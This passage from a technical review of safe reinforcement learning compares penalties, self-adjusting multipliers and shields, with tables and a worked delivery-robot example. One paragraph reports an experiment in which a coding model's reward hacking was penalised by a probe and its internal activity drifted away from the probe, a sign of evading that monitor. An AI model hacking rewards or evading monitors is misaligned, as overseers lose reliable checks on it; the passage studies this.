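where d is the limit and f is the observed failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, d = 0.03 and f = 0.01, ε is 0.0002. If failures exceed the limit, ε becomes negative, no action passes, and the program takes the one with the lowest score. Real failures thus tighten the shield, but this alone could not help the delivery robot while the alley and the long route both score 0.

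In the 2020 experiments on simulated robots, with four seeds and a limit of 0.03, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, including constrained policy optimization and a fixed penalty of 10 for each observed failure. The closest competing method also had a safety critic, but it used disagreement among several networks instead of deliberate overestimates. It also eventually reached almost no failures, but later in training.

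Failures remained even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the limit to 0, because the critic was still inaccurate early on. The failure rate took about 500 episodes to fall below the chosen limits. Their theoretical bound on failures tightens as the critic's overestimate of risk grows, but it uses the average overestimate across the policy's actions, so a critic could be pessimistic on average and still miss one kind of danger.

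### Correcting the scores that are too low

Choosing the action with the lowest score favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 0.2, and the critic's error on each is independently +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The lower of the two scores is 0.1 three times in four and 0.3 once in four, so it averages 0.15. With ten such actions, the lowest score averages just over 0.10. A learner that compares more actions is therefore more likely to find an underestimate.

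*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* measured this effect in two constrained methods, constrained policy optimization and a version of the self-adjusting λ. The paper compared the critics' estimates with the true cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes. Both critics' estimates were consistently too low.

Their remedy, MICE, adds a memory of unsafe states to the critic:

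1. It stores the unsafe states that the most recent policy visited.
2. It compares each new state with the ten most similar states in the memory. The closer they are, the larger the extra cost it calculates.
3. It adds this extra cost, multiplied by a factor β, to the observed cost when it trains the critic.
4. It compares the critic's estimates with the cost of recent runs. It raises β if the estimates were too low and lowers it if they were too high, and it shrinks β over time so that the correction eventually disappears.

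On eight simulated tasks with six seeds and a cost limit of 25, MICE had fewer violations than the methods it was compared with and earned a similar or higher reward. The critic's average error approached zero. A simpler remedy, taking the higher estimate from two separately trained critics, reduced the underestimate but didn't remove it.

The gain did not come from general caution. When the researchers replaced the memory with a fixed extra cost of 3, 5 or 15, the agent earned less reward, and it broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the scores of safe and dangerous actions alike, so it doesn't help the agent distinguish the alley from the long route.

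MICE can only store dangers that the agent has already met. The robot's first accident in the alley would add the alley to the memory, but until then the memory would contain nothing like it. The experiments also used exact costs supplied by the simulator. If the labels were wrong, as some of the Road Runner labels were, the memory would miss dangers or contain safe states.

### Retraining on new failures

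Retraining can fix a loophole in the safety model after the learner has found it. In Road Runner, retraining after 20 minutes of work on the labels prevented 95% of the remaining deaths. But this was one loophole in one game, and 100 deaths per million frames remained.

Wong and colleagues tested whether such a repair carries over to new runs. They trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored coding runs and used it as a penalty in new training. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds, none ended in hacking, and there was no sign of evasion. With seven new seeds, hacking was still suppressed, but the model's internal activity shifted away from the retrained probe about as much as it had from the original. Retraining greatly improved the probe, but the model was still under pressure to evade it when the order of the training data changed.

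Retraining also takes more human labour as the learner improves. Saunders and colleagues estimated this labour by multiplying the time per label by the number of frames per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed. In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds, one frame in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 examples, for a total of about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one frame in 100,000 showed an attempt, so collecting another 120 examples would take about 110 days of continuous watching.

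## Which method trains most stably?

No method is stable in every respect. Constrained optimization with a self-adjusting multiplier tends to make violations swing above and below their limit. Action shielding keeps violations steady but can leave the learner stuck. A fixed reward penalty keeps the learner's objective constant, but a penalty weight that works for one task often fails on the next.

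Training can be unstable in several ways. Return or cost can swing up and down within a run. A small change in a setting, such as λ or a step size, can change the outcome a lot. Runs with identical settings can also end differently because of their random seeds, which fix the network's starting values and the agent's random choices.

### A limit that holds only on average

With a 3% limit, the delivery robot's multiplier never settles, even when every measurement is exact. It keeps crossing 13.33, the value at which the robot changes routes.

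| Rounds | Route | Accident rate | λ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | Short | 30% | 13.50 |
| 51–56 | Long | 0% | 13.32 |
| 57 | Short | 30% | 13.59 |
| 58–66 | Long | 0% | 13.32 |
| 67 | Short | 30% | 13.59 |

From round 57 on, the accident rate averages exactly 3%, but neither policy is correct. The risky one has ten times the permitted accident rate, and the safe one earns 6 when the limit allows 6.4.

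This robot changes routes at once, but a neural network takes time to adapt. Suppose the robot keeps to its old route for ten more rounds after λ crosses 13.33. Then λ swings between 13.02 and 16.26, and the robot alternates between 12 rounds on the short route and 108 on the long one. The average is still 3%, but the risky rounds now come in long blocks.

### Damping the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the swings to the plain update, which makes λ a running total of past excess cost (integral control, in engineering terms). λ grows while cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as cost gets back to the limit. It then stays high and pushes cost too far down.

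Their update adds a proportional term, which depends on the current excess, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast cost is rising:

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess J_C − d, and I is the running total of Δ, which can't go below 0. The term ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or 0 if cost fell. The designer chooses the three K values, which are step sizes. Setting K_P and K_D to 0 gives the plain update.

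Suppose the robot can shift gradually between routes, and its accident rate falls by six percentage points per round. The running total starts at 13, with K_I = 1 and K_P = 10.

| Accident rate | λ, plain update | λ with the proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.27 | 15.97 |
| 24% | 13.48 | 15.58 |
| 18% | 13.63 | 15.13 |
| 12% | 13.72 | 14.62 |
| 6% | 13.75 | 14.05 |
| 0% | 13.72 | 13.42 |

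The plain λ is still rising when the accident rate has fallen to 6%. Adding the proportional term makes λ highest when the danger is greatest, and λ then falls as the robot improves, so the robot is less likely to overshoot.

The derivative term can act before the accident rate exceeds the limit. If the rate climbs from 0 to 2%, the plain update keeps lowering λ because 2% is still within the limit, whereas a derivative term with K_D = 50 raises λ by 1.

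For a policy with a single adjustable number x, Stooke and colleagues' analysis of the proportional term reduces to

ẍ + (A + βg′²)ẋ + αgg′ = 0

The dots mark rates of change during training, g is the excess cost at x, and g′ is its slope. The equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring. The integral term, with strength α, pulls towards the limit, and A is the friction already in the problem. The proportional term, with strength β, adds friction of βg′², which is never negative. The derivative term has no such guarantee, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may itself cause instability.

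In their 2020 experiments, simulated robots had to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. The plain update produced swings or overshoot that settled slowly in most environments. Raising K_I shrank the swings but eventually lowered the return, because λ jumped between extremes. The proportional term removed most of the swings and kept returns high over a wide range of K_I, and the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. However, Sootla and colleagues found in 2022 that the new update performed no better than the plain one on their tasks, even after considerable tuning.

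### Fixed and automatic weights compared

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how much an agent's return and cost depend on λ. They used four navigation tasks, in which a simulated robot has to circle, reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed values of λ and ten seeds per value, then plotted the final return and cost against λ. The best fixed value is the one at which the cost curve meets the limit of 25.

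That value differed from task to task, with no pattern a designer could use to guess it. Return fell at weights above it, so only a narrow range of weights gave both high return and acceptable cost. The plain automatic update matched the best fixed weight on the circle and goal tasks and beat it on the button and push tasks, although training on the push task had not fully settled. A fixed weight makes the agent cautious from the start, whereas the automatic λ starts near 0, so the agent learns the task first and brings its cost down later.

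They then compared the plain update with one that added a proportional term, using six seeds. The table gives the agent's best return within the cost limit and the share of later training steps at which cost exceeded that limit again.

| Task | Return, plain | Time over the limit, plain | Return, proportional | Time over the limit, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
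| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | – | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

The proportional term made λ smoother on every task, but cost stayed within the limit more often on only two of them. On the goal task, the agent never got its cost down to the limit. λ may have changed too slowly, since Spoor and colleagues set K_I to 0.0001, while the plain update had a step size of 0.035. They tried only one combination of settings and left out the derivative term, so the result is evidence that the method needs tuning, not that it doesn't work.

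Changing the cost limit changed the return almost in proportion. A straight-line trade-off would help explain why the choice of λ is so delicate, because the best policy would jump from one end of the line to the other at a single value of λ, as with the robot's two routes. Spoor and colleagues could not tell whether the straight line comes from how these four tasks define reward and cost.

They also suggest coping with the swings by saving the best policy seen during training and deploying that one. This would work for the delivery robot, but its return would be only 6, because the long route is the only policy within its limit that training ever produces.

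Researchers were still publishing remedies in 2026:

- *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances that push cost off course and compensates for them. The plain and three-term updates are special cases of its rule.
- *SGPC* (2026) blames the swings on λ falling as soon as the policy is within the limit, and keeps up some pressure after that point.
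- *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes λ from a fixed batch of recent runs, because the plain update is sensitive to how its step size compares with the policy's.
- *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with a harder version of the problem, in which a network outputs a separate multiplier for each state. The network makes the swings worse, so the method trains it towards calculated target values instead.

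### Many proposals, one action

A shield has no multiplier that can oscillate, but it can leave the learner without a signal for how to improve. The projection shield described earlier, which limits a robot to 1 metre per second near an obstacle, changes proposals of 1.5, 3 and 10 metres per second to 1, so they all lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2026).

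Aliasing does no harm if the best speed is 1 metre per second, but it can if the best speed is 0.6. A robot that proposes 3 would get the same result until its proposals fell below 1, so it can't learn from those results to slow down.

How this affects training depends on where the designer puts the shield. One option is to treat it as part of the environment, so that the learner's critic estimates the value of proposed actions. The other is to build it into the policy as a final layer, so that the critic estimates the value of executed actions and training works backwards through the shield. For a policy that outputs one definite action per state, the directions of improvement are averages of these products:

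- Shield in the environment: dQ/da · da/dθ
- Shield inside the policy: dQ/dã · dã/da · da/dθ

Here θ is an adjustable number in the policy network, a is the proposed action and ã is the executed one. For any proposal above 1 metre per second, ã is 1, so dã/da is exactly 0 and the product is too. In the first version, dQ/da would also be 0 if the critic were perfect. A real critic only approximates the flat region, and its errors may leave enough slope for training to move the robot's proposals out of it.

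Only the direction towards the limit disappears, so the robot can still improve its sideways speed. But where several limits meet at a corner, more directions disappear.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same wherever the shield is placed. They also proved that both placements produce identical updates for a common type of learner that samples actions from a learned distribution and estimates only the value of states. The choice therefore matters mainly for policies that output a single action rather than a distribution.

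### A penalty that restores the lost direction

The usual fix is to penalise the shield's corrections, as Elnagdi did. Here that means subtracting w(a − ã)² from the reward, where w is a weight. At w = 1, proposing 3 metres per second loses 4 points and proposing 2 loses 1, so the learner is again rewarded for slowing down.

Lowering the reward works when the shield is in the environment, but not when it is inside the policy, because the derivative of the shielded action with respect to the proposed action, dã/da, is still 0. Markgraf and colleagues therefore trained a second critic to predict future penalties from the proposed action. This critic's gradient reaches the policy without passing through the shield.

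Both repairs were tested on balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each method was trained seven times, with shields calculated from known models rather than learned ones. The table gives the average return of the deterministic learner, which chooses a single action for each state. Returns closer to 0 are better, and the repaired versions use the best of four weights.

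| Task | Shield in environment | With penalty | Shield inside policy | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −31.0 |
| Battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a repair, the shield inside the policy did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several runs never converged. The penalty critic fixed most of this. On the obstacle task, where the best safe action usually lies at the edge of the permitted set, a simpler repair did even better, at −26.1. This repair penalises only the distance between the current proposal and the executed action, without predicting later penalties. Training through the shield took 3 to 12 times as long as training with the shield in the environment.

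The repair also requires choosing a penalty weight, w, again. With the shield in the environment, raising w from 0.1 to 2 lowered the pendulum return from −13.2 to −45.5. The learner that picks actions at random was even more sensitive to the penalty, scoring −177 on the pendulum without one, −25 at w = 0.5 and −156 at w = 2. On the obstacle task, every weight tested made that learner worse.

### A shield that changes during training

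If a shield's critic keeps training, the learner's past experience can become misleading. Suppose the delivery robot's shield uses ε = 0.05 and a recovery policy that stays at the depot. The critic's score for the long route then drifts from 0.04 to 0.06, so the shield starts blocking it, and the return from proposing it falls from 6 to 0. If the robot learns from stored experience and half of its records predate the change, it values the route at about 3, which is wrong under both versions of the shield.

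The learner's response then changes the data the critic receives. If the robot stops proposing the long route, it collects no new trips there, so there is no new data to correct the score of 0.06.

A shield that reweights actions is less abrupt, since the same drift lowers the long route's weight only from 0.96 to 0.94. Ascari and colleagues' option shield works this way, and the agent quickly learned a near-optimal route on both of their maps, even when the critic was trained alongside it. They also calculated the critic's training targets partly from a copy of the network that moved only 0.5% of the way towards the current one at each update. With ten seeds per method, this is fair evidence that a critic can be trained online without destabilizing the learner. But the safety rules behind the critic's targets were correct from the start, so the critic had less to relearn than one trained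 on accidents.

### Scale, clipping and noise under a fixed penalty

If the penalty weight λ is fixed and the safety model is frozen, the reward function stays the same throughout training. But the penalty can be too large or too small relative to the rest of the reward.

If the delivery company multiplies all returns by 10, the weight needed to keep the robot off the short route rises from 13.3 to 133, and the old penalty of 20 has no effect. A self-adjusting λ, rising by 0.27 per round, would need 494 rounds to reach the new value instead of 50. To avoid this, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost part of each policy update to match the size of the reward part. Training then went almost identically when they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. A designer could also rescale costs this way with a fixed penalty, although Stooke and colleagues tested it only with an adjusting λ.

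Some training programs also clip rewards to between −1 and 1, as in the Space Invaders experiment described earlier. The effect depends on whether the program clips before or after subtracting the penalty. At λ = 20, the short route's penalised reward is 4 and the long route's is 6. Clipping these rewards turns both into 1, so the robot no longer has a reason to prefer either route. If the program clips before subtracting the penalty, the short route is worth 1 − 6 = −5 and the long one 1, and the robot easily learns to take the long route.

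Noise is a problem mainly when the penalty is for observed accidents. At λ = 20, a short trip then returns 10 without an accident and −10 with one, which gives an average of 4 and a standard deviation of about 9. The gap to the long route is only 2, so it takes roughly 80 trips before the gap is twice the standard error. The noise is greater when accidents are rare. If they were a hundred times rarer, λ would have to be 2,000 to keep the same average penalty, and the standard deviation would be about 109.

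A penalty based on the safety model's score avoids this noise because it subtracts 6 points from the reward for every short trip. Learned safety models therefore help make training stable, as long as their scores are right. A penalised agent may still start having accidents again after a long period without them if it forgets the earlier ones, as the Pong agent did.

Tuning the penalty can overcome much of this. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a fixed penalty chosen by grid search kept a simulated four-legged robot's body within 10° of level throughout learning, while a robot trained on speed alone tilted by more than 30°. But a search requires training many agents to get one good one. Ascari and colleagues likewise ran five seeds for every penalty size they considered.

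A penalty weight tuned on one set of scenarios may not work as well on another. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, studied heating and cooling systems that had to keep rooms comfortable at low cost. They first used a planner that doesn't learn by trial and error, which isolates the effect of the weight. On the 30 scenarios used for tuning, the best weight did as well as a hard constraint. On 48 new buildings, the same weight did 3.9% worse. A weight about a third as large did 7.5% worse than the constraint on the tuning scenarios and 379% worse on the new buildings.

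### All three on one learner

Chen and colleagues then trained the same kind of neural-network policy with a fixed penalty, a self-adjusting multiplier and a projection shield. The safety cost was observed discomfort, and the shield used a simple model of how each room heats up. The figures below show the total loss per step, in thousandths, which combines discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions. Lower values are better.

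| Training steps | Fixed penalty: loss | Discomfort | Multiplier: loss | Discomfort | Shield: loss | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 | 21.9 | 93.2 | 21.3 | 61.4 | 0.14 |
| 400,000 | 49.9 | 5.7 | 46.6 | 2.2 | 43.7 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 | 10.1 | 37.8 | 0.6 | 40.0 | 0.12 |
| 3 million | 47.1 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 1.6 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

The shield kept discomfort low and steady from the first measurement, but after about 1.3 million steps its energy cost and emissions began to climb in both runs. Chen and colleagues haven't found the cause. They suspect the learner credits the action it proposed, although the building receives the projected one. This would fit what Markgraf and colleagues found about aliasing.

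The multiplier method gave the lowest final loss, but it hadn't settled. λ was still rising at the end and had reached 61 in one run and 50 in the other. The two runs finished with losses of 21 and 35.

The fixed penalty did worst at keeping rooms comfortable, and its loss kept fluctuating. Its weight was almost four times what the planner needed, so in principle it wasn't too small. Chen and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak to learn from, because all the rooms in a building shared one reward and a single cold room barely changed it. The multiplier made that signal dozens of times stronger. Chen and colleagues didn't try a fixed penalty of that size, so a better-tuned one might have done much better. The later figures also rest on two runs per method, too few to rank the methods confidently.

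## How many violations happen during training under each method?

Shields usually have the fewest violations during training, because only a shield can stop a dangerous action before it takes effect. A penalty or a constraint has to change the policy first, and violations continue until it does. But a shield can block only the dangers its safety model detects, and training that model often requires violations too, which are left out if counting starts only when the task does.

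### A safe policy after 1,500 accidents

A safe final policy reveals little about how many accidents happened during training, as the delivery robot with a 3% limit shows. The multiplier λ starts at 0 and, with a step size of 1, needs 50 updates to pass 13.3, the value at which the robot first takes the long route. At 100 trips per update, the robot has by then made 5,000 trips on the short route and had an accident on 30% of them. That is about 1,500 accidents, as many as the limit allows in 50,000 trips. From then on the accident rate averages 3%, so an inspector who looked only at the later rounds would find nothing wrong.

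Each update raises λ by the step size η times the excess accident rate. The number of accidents above the limit during start-up is therefore about

Nλ* / η

where N is the number of trips per update and λ* is the value that λ has to reach. Here that is 100 × 13.3 / 1, or about 1,330. The limit would have allowed another 150 in 5,000 trips.

A step size of 10 would cut the total to about 150, but large steps can make λ jump between extremes later. The start-up is worse when accidents are rare. If accidents were ten times rarer and the limit ten times lower, λ* would be ten times larger, so at the same step size the robot would have about ten times as many accidents before it changed route, spread over a hundred times as many trips.

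The designer could instead start λ at 20, so that the robot begins on the long route. The robot would then stay on that route for 223 updates while λ fell by 0.03 per update, and would earn 6 per trip when the limit allows 6.4. To choose 20, the designer would also need to know roughly where λ ends up, and a self-adjusting multiplier is supposed to make that unnecessary.

With a fixed penalty, there is no wait for λ to adjust, but the violations may never stop. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* includes a grid world in which the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Agents with a precomputed shield had only a few violations and earned a high reward early on. In the Atari experiments described earlier, the penalised agents also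 kept causing catastrophes.

### One critic used in several ways

Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2020) still provides the most direct comparison of the methods. Most of the methods it tested shared one pre-trained safety critic and differed in how they used its score.

| Method | Use of the critic's score |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | None: it subtracted a fixed amount for each observed violation |
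| Critic penalty | Subtracted λ times the score from the reward, with a self-adjusting λ |
| Lagrangian | Kept the average score below a limit, with a self-adjusting λ |
| Lagrangian with a filter | Did the same, and also rejected actions that scored too high |
| Falling λ | Started with a high λ and lowered it to 0 on a schedule |
| Recovery RL | Handed control to a recovery policy when the score was too high |

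The experiments compared these methods, and a learner that ignored safety, on six simulated tasks with ten seeds each. In three tasks, an agent that knew its position had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. In a fourth, it had to navigate a maze using only camera images. In the other two, a robot arm had to lift a red block from among others without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more. One of these two tasks added a second arm that moved in and out of the workspace. A violation ended the episode.

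For each method, the researchers divided the number of successes by the number of violations, after adding 1 to both to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The other methods often completed about as many tasks but had many more violations. Recovery RL had a lower success rate than the next best method only on the task with the moving arm.

The ratio can exaggerate small differences when violations are rare. With 500 successes, a method scores 501 if it has no violations and 250.5 if it has one. Recovery RL had almost no violations on the easiest navigation task, so a few more or fewer could greatly change its lead there.

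The tuning also slightly favoured Recovery RL, because Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the critic's discount and threshold to suit it, then used the same values for the other methods. They did tune the penalty weights separately for each task, and the best fixed penalty ranged from 20 to 3,000. On the block task, the penalty and Lagrangian methods were more sensitive to their weights than Recovery RL was to its threshold. Each weight tested requires another training run with its own violations, and the published totals don't include those runs.

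### When the recovery policy was not enough

Recovery RL's results on the block tasks depended on how the recovery policy chose its actions. The model-free version was a neural network trained to output the action with the lowest score from the critic. The model-based version learned to predict how the scene would change, compared possible action sequences and picked the one with the lowest total score. Both versions did much better than the earlier methods on the four navigation tasks. On the two block tasks, only the model-based version did, and the model-free version was much weaker. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning several steps ahead makes up for some of the critic's errors.

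The recovery policy was usually already in control when a violation happened. On the block task without the moving arm, it was in control for 95% of violations in the model-free version and 98% in the model-based one. In the maze, the figures were 83% and 86%. A better critic might still help in these cases if it detected danger sooner.

With the moving arm, recovery was active for only 55% of violations in the model-free version and 27% in the model-based one, so the critic missed many dangers. In a test on a real surgical robot, which had to steer past obstacles using camera images, the critic missed every danger that led to a violation. Recovery RL's ratio there was still about three times that of the next best method, but the test compared it only with the Lagrangian method and the learner that ignored safety, with three runs each.

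Recovery RL was published without a proven limit on violations. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves a limit for a similar design. Its shield scores each action by the probability of an eventual violation if a backup policy takes over afterwards. With a fixed threshold on this score, small risks can add up. Suppose an action has a 3% chance of causing a crash but is otherwise harmless. A shield with a threshold just above 0.03 would accept it every time, and after 100 repetitions the chance of at least one crash would be 95%.

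Goodall and Belardinelli instead divide a total risk allowance among the steps of an episode. For an allowance of 3% over 100 steps, the threshold for each action is 0.0003. The probability of a violation during the episode then stays within the allowance if the scores are correct and the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state.

How early this protection begins depends on what the designer knows. If the designer knows every transition probability, the guarantee holds from the first episode. If the agent has to estimate those probabilities from its own data, the guarantee is statistical. The version that learns the critic directly, without a model of the environment, guarantees that the critic eventually converges but doesn't guarantee a limit on violations before then.

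### Counting the accidents in the pretraining data

The low violation counts for Recovery RL include only violations after pretraining. By then, Thananjeyan and colleagues had already caused many violations on purpose, including some on the block tasks, where they added noise to the arm's movements near the blocks.

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
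| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Blocks | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Blocks with moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Real surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

Including these violations doesn't change the order of the methods that shared the critic, because they all used the same data. It does affect the comparison with the fixed penalty, which used none of that data. If a penalised agent had 400 violations while learning the first navigation task, its total would be lower than Recovery RL's.

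The delivery robot's figures change in the same way. If the company estimates the short route's risk from 100 recorded trips, those trips cause about 30 accidents. This raises the shield's total from 0 to 30, and the total for the penalty of 20, which also uses the safety score, from 3 to 33. Both are still far below the 1,500 accidents under the multiplier that starts at 0 and learns from observed accidents.

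Pretraining violations should be counted separately, though, because people can supervise pretraining, run it at low speed and reuse the data for other tasks in the same environment. Pretraining may also need fewer violations than the table shows. On the block task, Recovery RL still did well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. If the share of violations stayed the same, those steps would include about 18 violations instead of 363. With fewer than 1,000 steps, performance fell sharply.

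### A shield that learns during the task

A shield can also learn its critic while the agent learns the task, so the count includes every violation. Ascari and colleagues tested this with their option shield, which reweights whole stretches of driving. They trained each method for 500,000 steps on two city maps, with ten seeds.

On the large map, pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours and a military zone was always off limits, so the safe route was a long detour. On the smaller map, described earlier, the car sometimes repeated its last move. The penalty and multiplier baselines chose among the same driving options as the shielded agent.

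With a critic learned during the task, the shield cut violations on the large map by 87% compared with an agent with no safety method, and by 83% compared with the multiplier. On the smaller map, it cut them by 80% compared with the multiplier and by 79% compared with the fixed penalty. Pretraining the critic brought violations close to zero on the large map and cut them by 99% on the smaller one, but those counts also exclude any violations during pretraining.

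Ascari and colleagues chose the penalty and multiplier settings for this comparison by trying a range of values. For the multiplier on the large map, they varied the cost limit and the step size, with three seeds per setting. These are the results with a limit of 0:

| Step size of λ | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

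Larger step sizes cut violations by three quarters, but the agent stopped reaching the goal. The average returns are consistent with all three runs reaching the goal at the smallest step size, two at the next, one at the next and none at the largest. For the main comparison, Ascari and colleagues chose a setting in which the agent still reached the goal, with a return of 0.602 and 773 violations.

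The fixed penalty was worse on this map. With penalties from 0.1 to 1, where reaching the goal earned 1, the agent never learned to reach the goal and still had about 140 violations. An 83% cut from 773 would leave the shielded agent with about 130, so the two agents probably had similar counts, but only the shielded one learned the route.

The smaller map showed no such conflict. Training with the multiplier produced between 77 and 95 violations at every setting, and the return barely changed. Raising the fixed penalty from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced violations only from 112 to 94. So tuning alone was unlikely to close the gap with the shield on either map.

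### Rules for the shield, accidents for the others

The option shield also had information that the penalty and the multiplier lacked. Its critic learned from hand-written safety rules, which used sensors to check the four neighbouring squares for pedestrians and military areas. The rules were correct and the sensors were always accurate. The shield could therefore identify driving into a pedestrian as unsafe before the car had hit one, and its critic could learn from near misses.

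The baselines could learn that a square was dangerous only by driving into it. For each violation, one lost reward and the other recorded a cost of 1. The 79% to 87% reductions therefore combine the effect of using a shield with the effect of knowing the rules, and the experiment can't separate them. A fairer test would add the critic's predicted risk to the baselines' penalty and cost. Recovery RL's comparison is more informative on this point because most of its methods shared a critic.

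*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a shield with a multiplier method for training controllers that also choose how long to wait between measurements. Both methods use the same check of whether the system would be unsafe one step ahead. If it would be, the shield overrides the controller, while the multiplier method lowers the reward and adjusts λ. The shield had no violations, as its design guarantees. On a simulated quadrotor, the multiplier method had a violation rate of 35% with its best saved policy and 59% with its final one.

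On a pendulum, the final multiplier policies had an average violation rate of 43%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. A spread that wide means some runs ended mostly safe and others mostly unsafe. The comparison supports the shield only when it was left on and its check was accurate enough to prevent all violations.

### Never making the same mistake twice

A shield doesn't need any safety data at the start if its designers accept one violation of each kind. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) adds an action masking table to an ordinary learner. Whenever an action turns out to be catastrophic, the program stores it with the state where the agent took it, and the mask then gives that action zero probability in that state. So the number of catastrophes can't exceed the number of dangerous state-action pairs.

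They tested this in 2022 on a grid where the lava moved between episodes. The agent earned 10 for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. The researchers hid the lava and told the agent only which layout it was in, so that stepping into lava on one square would teach it nothing about other squares.

Only the learner with the table converged quickly to the best policy. Without the table, the same learner amounts to one with a fixed penalty of 1,000, and it usually learned to stand still. Two versions of a method designed to avoid extreme losses made fewer mistakes than the learner with the table, but they also hardly moved. Every method except the learner with the table repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes.

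Agents can also share a table. Ten agents that shared one reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group. A fleet of delivery robots could do the same, so that one robot's accident would help the others avoid similar ones.

The method relies on three assumptions that Shperberg and colleagues describe as strong. The number of states must be finite, the list of mistakes must fit in memory, and the agent must have a way to learn which action was the mistake. The last is often the hardest to meet. On the ramp from the first section, the robot falls at C, but its mistake was to roll off the top at A. A table that stored only the last action before the fall would not help prevent another one.

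Chance accidents are also a problem. If the delivery robot blocked a route after its first accident there, it would give up the short route after about three trips on average. But if the long route had a 1% accident risk, the robot would eventually block that too, after an average of about 100 trips on it, and have no route left.

Replacing the table with a neural network would let the shield detect similar dangers in states the agent has never visited, but the shield would sometimes block a safe action or let the agent repeat a mistake. Shperberg and colleagues suggest using both, with the table to prevent exact repeats. MICE, the more recent method described earlier, also keeps a memory of unsafe states. It works with continuous positions and speeds, but it doesn't block any actions.

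### Limiting cost while the agent explores

Researchers working on constrained optimization have also tried to reduce violations during training. Exploration causes some of these violations. An off-policy learner can collect data with a different policy from the one it is training, and some learners use that policy to try actions that might earn a high reward. The usual constraint does not limit the violations those trials cause.

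*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* introduces COX-Q, which adds such a limit. Before each step, the program adjusts the action that the policy would normally take:

1. It predicts the cost of the normal action. If this is within the limit d, it looks for a change to the action that promises more reward.
2. If the predicted cost is above d, it looks for a change that doesn't lower the expected reward or raise the expected cost.
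3. It shortens the change if necessary, so that the predicted cost stays within d. If the predicted cost is already too high and the change would raise it further, it makes no change.
4. Over time, it reduces the largest change it allows if the cost of recent data is above the limit, and increases it again if there is room.

Suppose d is 5, the predicted cost is 3, and the cost rises by 4 for each unit of change. The largest change is then (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5 units.

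In experiments with ten seeds, four simulated robots had to move forward without breaking a speed limit. COX-Q kept the safety cost during data collection near or below the cost limit, especially in the middle and later parts of training. It did less well on navigation tasks, where costs were rare. The critic underestimated the cost early on, so the agent exceeded the cost limit in both training and testing. According to the paper, COX-Q can't control the safety cost of exploration while the critic is unreliable. Early training is also when a learner without a shield is likely to have the most violations.

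A driving simulation gives actual counts of collisions and departures from the road. The table compares COX-Q with two other methods. Wu and colleagues' method uses cautious cost estimates but no special exploration, and the other explores optimistically without limiting the cost of exploration. Each of the three was trained once, for 512,000 steps, and then drove 2,000 test runs.

| Scenario | Measure | COX-Q | Cautious estimates | Unlimited explorer |
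|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Unsafe events in training | 1,665 | 1,544 | 3,215 |
| | Collisions in tests | 99 | 186 | 97 |
| Intersection | Unsafe events in training | 1,123 | 739 | 3,589 |
| | Collisions in tests | 12 | 23 | 18 |
| T-junction | Unsafe events in training | 1,794 | 1,675 | 3,837 |
| | Collisions in tests | 21 | 36 | 28 |

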